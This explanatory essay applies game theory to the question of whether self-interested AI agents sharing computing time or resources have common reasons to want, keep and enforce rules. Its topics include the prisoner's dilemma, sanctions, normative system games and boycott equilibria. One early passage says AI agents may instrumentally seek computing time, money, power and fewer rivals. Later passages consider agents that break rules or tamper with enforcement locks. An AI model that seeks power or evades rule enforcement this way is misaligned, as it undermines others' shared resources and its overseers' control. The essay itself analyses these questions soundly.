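# Whether self-interested AI agents can share a motive to keep a common rule

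## Why wanting a rule is not yet a reason to keep it

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting for itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of farmers who routinely dose their animals with antibiotics. Each farmer benefits, but the growing resistance harms everyone. People have habits, norms and institutions that help them out of such situations. Willis and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether AI agents (programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal) will have anything similar. So it matters whether agents that lack these could still have a reason to keep a common rule, and whether that reason would be the same for all of them.

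Suppose six AI agents, each working for a different firm, share a pool of computing time under a rule that sets a daily quota. An agent that overdraws gets 15 extra hours, but the overload crashes other jobs and the pool loses 30 hours, 5 from each agent's share. The agent that overdrew therefore gains 10 hours overall, while every other agent loses 5. If all six overdraw, each gains 15 hours but loses 30, and so ends the day 15 hours worse off than if all had kept to the quota.

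Suppose that the six are self-interested, meaning that each chooses whatever best serves its own goals and gives no weight to the others' goals or to the rule. Three things that ordinary speech runs together then come apart:

- An agent has a *reason to want the rule* if it is better off when everyone complies than when no one does. All six have this reason, and it is worth 15 hours a day to each.
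- An agent has a *reason to comply* if it is better off complying than breaking the rule, given what the others do. None of the six has it. Overdrawing pays 10 hours whether the other five all comply or all overdraw.
- An agent has a *reason to enforce* if it is better off helping to detect or punish violations than leaving this to others. Say that one agent overdraws, and that finding and stopping it would take 8 hours of searching through logs. The search would save the five victims 25 hours between them but the searcher only 5, so no one has this reason either.

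An AI agent can want computing time without valuing it for its own sake, because more computing time, more money and fewer rivals able to interfere will usually help whether its goal is to prove theorems or to run a warehouse. The same reasoning applies to power in general, but people disagree about how far real AI systems would follow it, and that disagreement is relevant to proposals to bind them by property and contract law.

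### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest model of this predicament has two players and one round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod later made standard, and with "keep" and "break" in place of silence and confession, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

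| | Other keeps the rule | Other breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Break** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player keeps the rule, a player gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the other player breaks it, a player gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the rule is better in both cases, so both players break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Both breaking the rule is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

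*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classes the dilemma as a commitment problem. Even when both players have complete information and can talk for as long as they like, each still gains by breaking whatever they agreed, so a promise has no force unless a player can bind itself to keep it. A player that could bind itself to keep the rule if and only if the other does would solve the problem, because the other would then prefer to keep it too.

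Larger groups face versions of the same game. The best known is the biologist Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, in which herdsmen ruin an open pasture because each gets all the income from an extra cow but bears only a share of the damage. The pasture and the pool of computing time are both common-pool resources, which many can draw on and which collapse if overused. Researchers have since put language-model agents in charge of a simulated fishery of this kind. In the example of the six agents, the temptation to break the rule stays constant, but in other cases it can grow as more people comply. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Hardin, this happens because the herdsmen who hold back leave more grass for the one who does not.

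### When the threat of ending cooperation is enough

Now let the two players meet repeatedly, each seeing after every round what the other did. Each values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they keep the rule until someone breaks it and then break it in every later round. A player whose partner follows this strategy can compare two streams of payoffs, one from keeping the rule and one from breaking it.

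- Keeping the rule for good brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
- Breaking it now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the rule and breaking it are both worth 6. At 0.8, keeping it is worth 15 and breaking it 9. At 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4, so the rule fails. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats the discount factor as the probability that the interaction continues. If the players have no other reason to discount the future, the threshold is then a 50% chance that they meet again.

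The threat must also be one that the injured player would carry out, and in this case it is. Once the partner breaks the rule in every round, breaking it earns 1 and keeping it earns 0, so punishing serves the punisher's own interest. Grim trigger therefore gives both players a reason to comply and, after a breach, a reason to enforce. But after a breach both would be better off forgiving it and returning to 3 each, and a player who expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the rule.

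In theory, a known last round defeats the argument. Neither player can threaten later punishment in that round, so both break the rule. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they break it then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely behave this way. In long games of fixed length, they cooperate about as much as in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suggests that the assumptions about perfect rationality are unrealistic. Some theories of equilibrium also avoid the collapse. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player follows grim trigger with one fixed probability at every point of the game, and full cooperation can survive a known end if enough rounds of punishment remain to outweigh the gain from a single breach. It is hard to say which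 of these theories would fit AI agents, but an agent that reasons backwards without error might be worse at cooperating than a person who does not reason this way.

Mistakes also damage cooperation. Under grim trigger, one misread log entry ends it for good. Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder, but two players who follow it and sometimes err fall into long runs of alternating breaches. In a long game, their average payoff falls towards that of two players choosing at random, which with these numbers is 2.25 instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

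### Sanctions, and who pays for them

If one agent in a group of six breaks the rule, ending cooperation permanently also punishes the five that complied. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* objects to withdrawal as a remedy because, although it stops the exploitation, it also deprives the cooperators of all the benefits of cooperation. The alternative is a sanction, a penalty imposed on an agent because it broke the rule.

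Write g for the gain from breaking the rule, p for the chance of detection and s for the size of the sanction. An agent that weighs expected gains and losses will comply if

p × s ≥ g.

For the pool of computing time, the gain g is 10 hours. If a breach is detected one time in four, the sanction must be at least 10/0.25 = 40 hours. The threat of ending cooperation in the two-player game fits the same formula, with certain detection, a gain of 2, and a sanction of 2 points lost in every later round.

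The formula leaves out some practical difficulties. An agent that holds only 20 hours of computing time cannot lose 40, so no sanction in computing time will deter it until the chance of detection reaches one half. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because an agent that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If compliant agents face a 5 per cent chance of punishment, breaking the rule raises that chance by only 20 percentage points, and the sanction has to rise to 50 hours. Agents that would like to break the rule will also try to lower p, since, as Willis and colleagues note, shirking can be difficult to detect and benefits those who escape punishment. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models, likewise stresses what agents can observe and which rewards and punishments they can carry out.

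Someone has to search the logs and collect the 40 hours, but the search takes 8 hours and saves the searcher only 5. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes the general difficulty, known as the second-order problem. When punishing uses up the punisher's own resources, cooperators who leave it to others do better than those who punish, so punishment is itself a collective good with its own free riders. This can undo the original solution, because breaking the rule becomes safe again as punishers become rarer.

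A search that took less time or stopped more offenders would change the problem without removing it. If one search would stop two offenders, it would take the searcher 8 hours and save it 10. An agent that was sure nobody else would search would then do so itself, but it would still prefer that another agent did. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and in a group whose members cannot predict one another, probably nobody volunteers. The hardest case is third-party punishment, where the violation did not directly harm the agent that imposes the sanction, so that agent has no loss of its own to stop.

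In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) cite laboratory and field evidence that people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will not recur, and treat this as a puzzle for evolutionary theory. A self-interested agent in the sense used here has no such disposition, so it needs another reason to enforce the rule.

One possibility is to punish those who fail to punish. *On the role of hypocrisy in escaping the tragedy of the commons* models this, treating complying and punishing as separate choices with separate costs, so an agent can comply without punishing, or punish others for a breach that it commits itself. Punishers in the model act against both failures to comply and failures to punish, and for some values of the costs this solves the second-order problem. Another possibility is to pool the expense of punishing. Ozono, Jin and colleagues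 (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, let group members pay into a fund that a leader could use to punish any of them. The leader no longer bears the cost alone, but each member now has to decide whether to pay, and one who does not may still benefit from the order that the others fund.

### Why the same machinery supports bad rules

The threshold for δ and the sanction condition do not depend on whether the rule is good. Fudenberg and Maskin gave the standard general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (2008, reprinted from 1986). If players are patient enough, an infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every achievable set of average payoffs that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. With more than two players, the proof needs a further technical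 condition. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because they knew the basic idea before anyone published it.

In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the worst that one player can force on the other is 1 per round. A lopsided rule might let player A defect every second round while requiring player B always to cooperate. A then averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If any departure from the rule triggers mutual defection forever, which would bring B only 1 per round, B will comply once the discount factor δ reaches about 0.85. B therefore has a reason to comply with a rule that exploits it, and even to want that rule if the only alternative is no rule. The calculation also leaves out losses to outsiders, so two agents that split the proceeds of a theft can sustain a rule of silence in the same way that two honest agents sustain a quota. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point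 in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

The abundance of equilibria also limits what the theory can predict. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that assuming equilibrium rules out almost no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Universal rule-breaking remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) reported experiments with people in which cooperation declined with experience where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not reliably increase where it could. A discount factor above 0.5 therefore makes compliance possible, but does not make it likely or determine which rule the agents will follow.

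### A common motive and its look-alikes

Suppose that all six agents keep to the quota for a month. There are several ways in which this could have come about.

The agents may have a common motive, meaning one consideration that gives every agent a reason to comply. Fear of the 40-hour sanction would be an example if each agent faces the sanction and would overdraw without it. Each still cares only about its own hours, but they all have the same reason to comply. All six also want the rule to exist, but that wish is not a common motive because it gives none of them a reason to comply.

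Agents may also keep the same rule for different reasons. One agent has little work this month and no use for extra hours. Another is trying to win a client who dislikes rule-breakers, a third fears the sanction, and the rest expect that a breach would end the arrangement. Their logs look the same as those of agents who share one motive. But if the monitoring system fails, agents who all comply out of fear of the sanction lose their reason on the same day, whereas in the mixed group only the third agent does. A common motive is easier to understand and design for, but it is not necessarily more reliable, because all the agents can lose it at once.

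An agent may also value the rule for its own sake. Willis and colleagues distinguish norms that last because following them is in agents' interest from norms that last because agents have internalised them. An agent that has internalised the quota would keep to it even if it could gain 10 hours by breaking it with no chance of detection, so by definition it is not purely self-interested. While the monitoring works and the sanction is large enough, an observer cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has internalised the rule or follows it out of self-interest. To find out, the observer needs a case in which the agent knows it would gain by breaking the rule.

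## Two agents and one resource: compliance as a game

Computer scientists were writing common rules for artificial agents long before language models, and at first they assumed that the agents would obey. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, where the members of a university department each program their own. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and negotiating at every step would leave the robots little time for their tasks. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, a restriction on what the robots may do that the designers fix in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, even without anyone directing them.

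Following such a law can require long detours. The simplest traffic law in the paper is for robots that cannot sense each other, and it sends them all round a grid in one fixed loop through every square. They never collide, but a robot whose target is an adjacent square may have to circle the whole grid to reach it, which takes almost 10,000 moves on a 100 by 100 grid. With ten robots on that grid, a shortcut would rarely cause a collision, so a programmer who cares only about one robot has a reason to allow it. Shoham and Tennenholtz write that the guarantee against collisions holds only "provided that all programmers abide by the law".

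In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that if each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a social law. He therefore looked for stable laws. A law is stable if it guarantees each agent a minimum payoff and neither agent can guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the other keeps it. Some situations have no stable law. For example, the prisoner's dilemma has none if the minimum is 3 points each, because only a law that makes both players cooperate could guarantee that, and a player who breaks this law while the other keeps it gets 5.

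### A rule as a set of forbidden moves

In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) treat compliance with a rule as a choice in a game. They model the system as a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is a move by one agent, which either changes the state or leaves it the same. A rule, which they call a normative system, is a set of forbidden arrows. It can forbid any arrows as long as every state keeps at least one permitted arrow, so that the system never gets stuck. An agent's forbidden arrows disappear from the graph only if that agent complies.

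In the paper's running example, two agents want the same resource, which they cannot share. Either agent 1 or agent 2 holds it, which gives two states. The holder can keep the resource or hand it over, so there are four possible transitions. The rule forbids keeping it, so if both agents comply, the resource passes back and forth between them forever.

Each agent has a ranked list of goals, and its score is the rank of the highest goal that the graph guarantees, no matter who holds the resource at the start. The table below gives the version of the list used in the lecture *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) and shows which goals an agent achieves in each situation.

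| Rank and goal | Neither complies | Both comply | Only the other complies | Only this agent complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It may get the resource at some point | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Events may unfold so that getting it always stays possible | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. It may reach a point from which it could keep the resource for good | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4. Whatever happens, getting it stays possible | yes | yes | yes | yes |
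| 5. It may reach a point after which it is certain to hold the resource for good | no | no | no | no |
| 6. Whatever happens, it will get the resource again and again | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7. Whatever happens, it will reach a point from which it could keep the resource for good | no | no | yes | no |
| 8. It always holds the resource | no | no | no | no |
| **Score** | **4** | **6** | **7** | **4** |

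Without the rule, each agent scores 4. It might get the resource, but the other might also hold on to it for ever. If both comply, each is certain to get it again and again, which scores 6. An agent that breaks the rule while the other complies scores 7, because the resource is sure to reach it and it can then keep it. The payoffs in the game are the gains over having no rule, so each agent's score minus 4 (agent 1's payoff comes first):

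| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 breaks the rule** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents want the rule, since each gets 2 if both comply and 0 if neither does. But if agent 2 complies, agent 1 gets 3 by breaking the rule and only 2 by keeping it, and the same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 complies. Mutual compliance is therefore not an equilibrium.

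The other three outcomes are all equilibria. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 would fall from 3 to 2 by complying too, and agent 1 would stay at 0 if it stopped, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. The same holds if only agent 2 complies. If neither complies, an agent that began to comply alone would still get 0. Mutual compliance, the only outcome that both agents prefer to having no rule, is therefore the only one that is not an equilibrium.

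This is almost a prisoner's dilemma, except that an agent that complies alone is no worse off than if neither complied. The lone complier loses goal 3, the chance of keeping the resource for good, but this loss does not count because goal 4 ranks higher and still holds. If goals 3 and 4 were swapped, the lone complier's payoff would be −1 and the game would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs are also only ranks. A payoff of 3 is better than a payoff of 2 for the same agent, but the numbers do not show by how much, and they cannot be meaningfully compared between agents. Nor can they be meaningfully added up over many rounds, which is necessary for calculating a discount factor. Ågotnes and colleagues note that a designer could instead give each goal a number on a common scale, and that their results would still hold.

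### Rules that agents want and rules that they keep

Two tests for a rule follow from this. A rule is *individually rational* if every agent is better off when all comply than when there is no rule, and so has a reason to want it. A rule is a *Nash implementation* if universal compliance is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent does better by being the only one to break the rule. A rule can pass this second test even if an agent would do equally well by breaking it.

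The ban on keeping is individually rational but is not a Nash implementation. Each of the two states has two arrows, and a rule can forbid at most one arrow from each state, so there are nine possible rules, including one that forbids nothing. Ågotnes lists both agents' scores under all nine. These scores show that no other rule is individually rational and that the other seven rules that forbid something are all Nash implementations.

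Some of the seven rules that pass the second test are bad. One requires agent 1 always to hand the resource over and leaves agent 2 free to keep it. Agent 1 scores 4 whether it obeys or not, so it gains nothing by disobeying. Another rule forbids both agents from ever handing the resource over. Under that rule both scores drop from 4 to 0, because an agent that starts without the resource will never get it, and that agent would not help itself by breaking the rule. So in this example there is no rule that the agents both want and would both keep.

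### How hard it is to find a suitable rule

A program can check whether a given rule is a Nash implementation by computing each agent's score with everyone complying and with that agent alone breaking the rule, then comparing the two. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph and the goals, so the check stays manageable for fairly large systems.

Finding out whether any suitable rule exists is much harder. Ågotnes and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, both for individually rational rules and for Nash implementations. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some of the difficulty comes from the number of possible rules, which is 3 to the power of 40, or about 12 billion billion, for a system with 40 states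 and two arrows out of each.

The proof translates a logic puzzle into a search for a rule. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. For each variable, the graph has one branch for "true" and one for "false", and the rule must close exactly one of the two to serve the agent's goal. A rule that serves the agent therefore exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The proof uses a single agent, so the difficulty cannot come from conflict between agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already found that designing useful laws for obedient agents is NP-complete in general.

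A designer can therefore test a rule that has worked elsewhere, or a few promising candidates, but cannot count on a general procedure that finds a rule or shows that there is none. If a search finds no rule, the designer may not know whether to keep looking or to change the system. Ågotnes reports that the problem is also NP-complete when the rule must achieve a particular objective, so the same difficulty applies. These are worst-case results, and a real system may have a structure that makes the search easier, but richer rules can make it harder. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) allows a rule to have several normative states, and constructing such a rule is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

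### Goals about what must happen and what may happen

Whether an agent benefits from a rule depends partly on the form of its goals. *Normative System Games* separates universal goals, which must hold in every possible course of events ("the robots never collide"), from existential goals, which must hold in at least one ("I could still reach the loading bay"). A rule removes moves, and with them some possible courses of events. This can't undo a universal goal that already held, but it can remove every course of events that satisfied an existential goal. If everyone complies, an agent with only universal goals therefore never loses from a new rule, and an agent with only existential goals never gains from one.

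The same reasoning applies to an agent's own decision to comply, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. An agent that complies removes some of its own moves and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If all its goals are universal, this cannot lower its score, so it never gains by breaking a rule. If all its goals are existential, complying cannot raise its score, so it never has a reason to comply. In a group with only universal goals, every rule would be a Nash implementation. The two agents with the resource face a conflict because their lists mix both kinds of goal. They gain goal 6, which is universal, from the rule, but goal 7, which includes the possibility of keeping the resource for good, gives them a reason to break it.

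The paper does not discuss agents that value power, so any conclusion about them is an inference. If an agent values power in the sense of keeping as many outcomes as possible open, its goals are existential and no rule can benefit it. In the resource example, an agent whose list stopped at goal 3 would score 3 without the rule and 2 with it. A group of such agents would have no reason to want any rule, let alone a common motive to keep one.

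But this is a weak notion of power, because it counts an outcome as open to an agent even if only another agent's generosity could bring it about. Someone who wants power usually wants to be able to achieve things whatever the others do, and a rule that restricts the others can increase that ability. A trader who can rely on others not to empty the warehouse has more real options than one who cannot. An agent that values power in this stronger sense can want a common rule, even though its own compliance still removes some of its options and adds none. It is then in the same position as the two agents with the resource, because it wants the rule but gains by breaking it.

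### Rules that survive some defection

If no rule makes compliance rational for everyone, a designer can look for one that works even when some agents ignore it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, give several reasons to do this. Incentives cannot achieve every objective, and some agents will misbehave even against their own interests, as a computer virus does. Penalties require someone to detect the breach and may be hard to impose across borders. An agent may also break a rule because the message announcing it never arrived.

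Their example is a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. Under the rule, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all at its next turn. The objective is for each agent to repeatedly hold everything it needs at the same time.

If *a* ignores the rule, it can keep the printer for ever and *b* will never be satisfied. If *b* ignores it, *a* may never be satisfied. If *c* and *d* both ignore it, they can take both scanners, and *b* again goes without. The rule therefore works if *a* and *b* comply together with at least one of the other two. Ågotnes and colleagues define a rule's resilience as the largest number of agents that can break it, whichever agents they are, without defeating the objective. Here the resilience is 0,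 because a single breach by *a* or *b* can defeat the objective. If *a* leaves the room, the rule works when any two of the remaining three comply, so the resilience rises to 1. If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, it is 2, since two of them can keep a PC each for ever while the other two take turns with the third.

Resilience measures the damage that defection does, but does not give agents a reason to comply. In the first version of the example, the arrangement depends on *a*, but *a* has what it needs while it holds the printer, and *b* bears the loss. In the version with resilience 2, an agent that likes to have a PC all the time would rather be one of the two that keep theirs than one of the two that share. Robustness may even weaken the motive to comply, because an agent that knows the system will survive its breach need not fear bringing it down.

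Checking robustness, or whether a given group's compliance is enough, is co-NP-complete in general, so a counterexample is easy to verify but may be hard to find. For a universal objective, such as the one in the computer room, the check takes only polynomial time because further compliance can never undo the result. For other objectives, further compliance can undo it, since each additional agent that complies removes moves on which the objective may depend.

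### Preventing, punishing and paying

Another approach is to take the choice away. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast regimentation, which makes violations impossible, with enforcement, which leaves them possible and punishes them. For the two agents, regimentation could be a software lock that passes the resource on after every turn, so that both get 2. Since the ban on keeping is individually rational, both have a reason to accept the lock, although each would prefer one that binds only the other. A rule that nobody can break is no longer a shared rule in the sense used here. The important questions are then who controls the lock and whether an agent can tamper with it.

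Not every rule can be built into a system in this way. A library cannot make it impossible for a reader to keep a book for more than two weeks. Regimentation is also supposed to make a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, although Grossi and colleagues remark that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally. Punishment keeps the flexibility, but a sanction can be too large as well as too small. If the first breach brings the maximum penalty, the offender has nothing to lose by committing more. As a middle course, the system can let an action happen, check it later and reverse it if it broke the rule. Suppose that a rule forbids throwing a six. A system that can only block actions in advance has to prevent every throw, while one that can reverse them only has to cancel the sixes. This works where actions are reversible, as in a database, but not where the harm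 is done at once.

A designer could also buy compliance. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, treat a social law as something to buy at auction. Each agent privately knows what it costs to give up one of its actions. It reports a cost, and the mechanism chooses the restrictions and pays the agents for them. An agent gains nothing by exaggerating its cost, because the payment for each restriction is the highest cost it could have reported and still sold that restriction.

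Suppose an agent's true cost is 5 per restriction, and the mechanism buys three restrictions from it if it reports less than 8, one if it reports between 8 and 12, and none above that. If the agent reports 5, it receives 8 for each of two restrictions and 12 for the third, a total of 28. Its costs are 15, so it gains 13. If it reports 9 instead, it sells only one restriction for 12 and gains 7. An agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and no agent expects to lose by taking part. Among all mechanisms with these two properties, this one gives the designer the highest expected profit. The computation is NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues translate it into a standard form of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist.

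In their example, two agents write data to a shared storage device and cause an error if both write at once. When the agents' costs are known, the best of the rules listed forbids each agent to write while the other has control. It is worth 90 to the designer and costs 25, for a profit of 65, compared with 32 for having no rule. A more elaborate rule also stops agent 2 from holding on to the storage without writing. Agent 2 can then no longer keep control, and agent 1 can always get it eventually. This is an example of the stronger kind of power, in which restricting one agent gives another an ability it lacked. The additional restriction costs 15 and adds only 8 in value, so the designer does better without it.

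Wu and colleagues claim too much when they call their method self-enforcing. They treat compliance as voluntary because each agent can expect the payment to cover its costs, but they do not model an agent that takes the money and then breaks the rule. An agent that has sold its right to write out of turn may still gain by doing so after being paid. The payment gives it a reason to accept the rule, but it would have a reason to comply only if the system blocked the forbidden action or the designer withheld the money until someone had verified the agent's conduct.

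### What a single choice leaves out

In *Normative System Games*, each agent decides permanently, before the system starts, whether to comply with the rule. Neither agent can promise to comply on the condition that the other does, although such a promise would solve the prisoner's dilemma and would work here too. Software agents might be able to make such promises if they could inspect each other's code and trust that it would not change.

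Agents that choose only once also cannot learn which rules bring better results. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulates cars that meet repeatedly at junctions, and rules that bring better results spread through the population. In one example, two cars reach a junction together. If both go, they collide and get 0 each. A car that goes while the other stops gets 1, and a car that stops gets 0.7. If the rule is that the car on the left gives way, neither car gains by breaking it, because the left car would get 0 instead of 0.7 and the right car would get 0.7 instead of 1. Under this rule, a car that is on the left half the time averages 0.85. A rule that everyone must always stop brings only 0.7 and is not stable, since a car that goes while the others stop gets 1.

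Learning of this kind helps where an agent already does best by complying when others comply, as at the junction. It would not sustain the ban on keeping the resource, because when almost everyone hands the resource over, the few that keep it do better, and others would copy them.

Repeated dealings could still give the agents a motive to comply if each could respond to a breach, but this fails when there is only one resource. Once agent 2 decides to keep it, only agent 2 has any further moves, and agent 1 has nothing left to withhold. A threat to stop cooperating works only if the injured agent still controls something the offender wants. Otherwise, the response has to come from another party that controls something the offender wants.

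## Two buyers and a dishonest seller: punishment without a state

A cheated customer can usually withhold something the seller wants, the money for the next purchase. But one customer's money may be too little to matter, and a second customer, who lost nothing, has no obvious reason to give up a purchase for the first one's sake. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this situation in *What is Law?* (2011) because they wanted to show that a group can have law without a state to enforce it. Their model has two buyers and one seller, and the only penalty is a boycott.

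### When two boycotters deter and one does not

Buyers A and B can each buy one unit from the seller in every period, without end. Each pays the price P in advance. Delivering the good as promised costs the seller c, so an honest sale earns it P − c. Now and then the seller can save c by delivering something worthless to one of the buyers and still keep the payment.

If one buyer stays away for the next period, the seller loses one honest sale, which is worth δ(P − c) today, where δ is the discount factor. If both stay away, it loses twice that. A lone boycott therefore fails to deter if c > δ(P − c), and a joint boycott deters if c < 2δ(P − c). Solving each inequality for c gives the range in which the buyers need each other:

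δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

With a price of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bounds are 9/1.9 = 4.74 and 18/2.8 = 6.43. A cost of 5.5 lies between them. An honest sale then earns the seller 4.5, so it loses 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 from a lone boycott and 8.1 from a joint one. Cheating saves 5.5, so it is profitable if one buyer boycotts but not if both do.

This range depends on two restrictions. First, the seller never has a chance to cheat both buyers in the same period. If it could, it would save 11 and lose only 8.1, and no cost within the range would make the boycott work. Second, a boycott lasts one period. If A alone stayed away for two periods, the seller would lose 4.05 + 3.65 = 7.7, which is more than it saved, so A could protect itself without B's help. A joint boycott takes effect sooner and protects both buyers, but with these numbers A needs B's help only because the model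 limits how long A can stay away.

### Why the other buyer joins

A boycott hurts the buyers too. Suppose the good is worth 15 to each of them and the seller gets a chance to cheat a given buyer in one period out of ten. A buyer who keeps buying from a seller that takes every chance still gets 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5 per period on average, while a buyer who stays away gets nothing. Once the seller has cheated A, a boycott will not bring the money back, so even A would do better to buy again, as would B, who has lost nothing.

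This is a case of the second-order problem. Hadfield and Weingast exclude the option of also punishing those who fail to punish. They find it hard to explain why anyone would do this, and the buyers may not agree on which acts deserve punishment.

Their own solution depends on what joining a boycott reveals about a buyer. The buyers judge the seller by a common standard, such as the rulings of a merchants' court. The standard only partly matches each buyer's needs, and only that buyer knows how well. If B stops buying after the seller has cheated A, then A and the seller can infer that B still finds the arrangement worthwhile. If B buys as usual, they infer that B does not. A then has no reason to boycott next time, since a lone boycott achieves nothing, and the seller has no reason to behave. B therefore joins the boycott to prevent that inference, whether or not B cares about A.

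Suppose that the common standard condemns half of the acts that B itself regards as cheating. While the threat of a boycott holds, the seller avoids those acts, and B's average payoff rises from 3.5 to 4.25. That extra 0.75 in every later period is worth 0.75 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.75 today. Joining the boycott costs 3.5, so B joins. In general, if V is the value of the good, θ the chance of cheating in any period and r the share of such acts that the common standard condemns, joining pays if

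r ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((1 − θ)V − P)/(θV).

In the example, r must be at least 0.26, so a standard that covers just over a quarter of what B resents is enough. A less patient buyer, or one whom the seller rarely cheats, would need a standard that covers more.

Doubts about the other buyer raise the requirement. B gets its 6.75 only if A stays away as well, so when r is 0.5, B must think A is at least 52 per cent likely to do so. The seller also estimates how likely the buyers are to stay away. If it expects each to do so with a probability of only 0.6, its expected loss is 4.86, so cheating is profitable.

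### The equilibrium, step by step

Play in each period runs as follows:

1. Each buyer decides whether to buy, and pays in advance if it does.
2. The seller learns whether it has a chance to cut costs on one of the two contracts. It predicts how the common standard would classify the shortcut and takes it only if the standard would allow it.
3. Both buyers see what the seller delivered. If a buyer thinks that the seller has cheated it, it complains, and the institution behind the standard announces whether the act was wrongful.
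4. After a wrongful act, both buyers stay away for one period and then return.
5. If either buyer fails to stay away, neither ever boycotts again, and from then on the seller takes every chance to cheat.

Nobody gains by departing from this plan. The seller would save 5.5 but lose 8.1. A buyer that skipped a boycott would save 3.5 but lose protection worth 6.75. After a refusal, a buyer that boycotted alone would give up 3.5 and deter nobody. These checks cover what happens after a breach as well as before it, so the threat is credible. If nobody makes a mistake, the seller never breaks the standard and no boycott happens, so an outside observer would see honest trade without any enforcement.

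Both buyers have the same motive to enforce the rule, because each wants to protect its own later purchases. The seller complies only because it fears the boycott. It has no reason to want the rule, since without one it could cheat more often, saving 5.5 each time, and never lose a sale. This might change if the agents took turns buying and selling. Cheating costs the victim 15 and saves the cheat 5.5, so an agent that expected to be on each side equally often would want the rule, and the threat of a boycott could also give it reasons to comply and to enforce. Hadfield and Weingast do not model this case.

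Both buyers would keep such an arrangement going, but neither would start it. In Hadfield and Weingast's account of how it starts, A stays away from the seller for two periods and announces whose standard it is applying, and B joins in the second period. With the numbers above, A gives up 3.5 in the first period and 3.15 in the second, discounted to today, for a total of 6.65. The protection starts only in the third period and is worth 6.08 today. A would therefore not begin, even if it were certain that B would follow, and neither would B in A's place.

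### Why private standards need a public one

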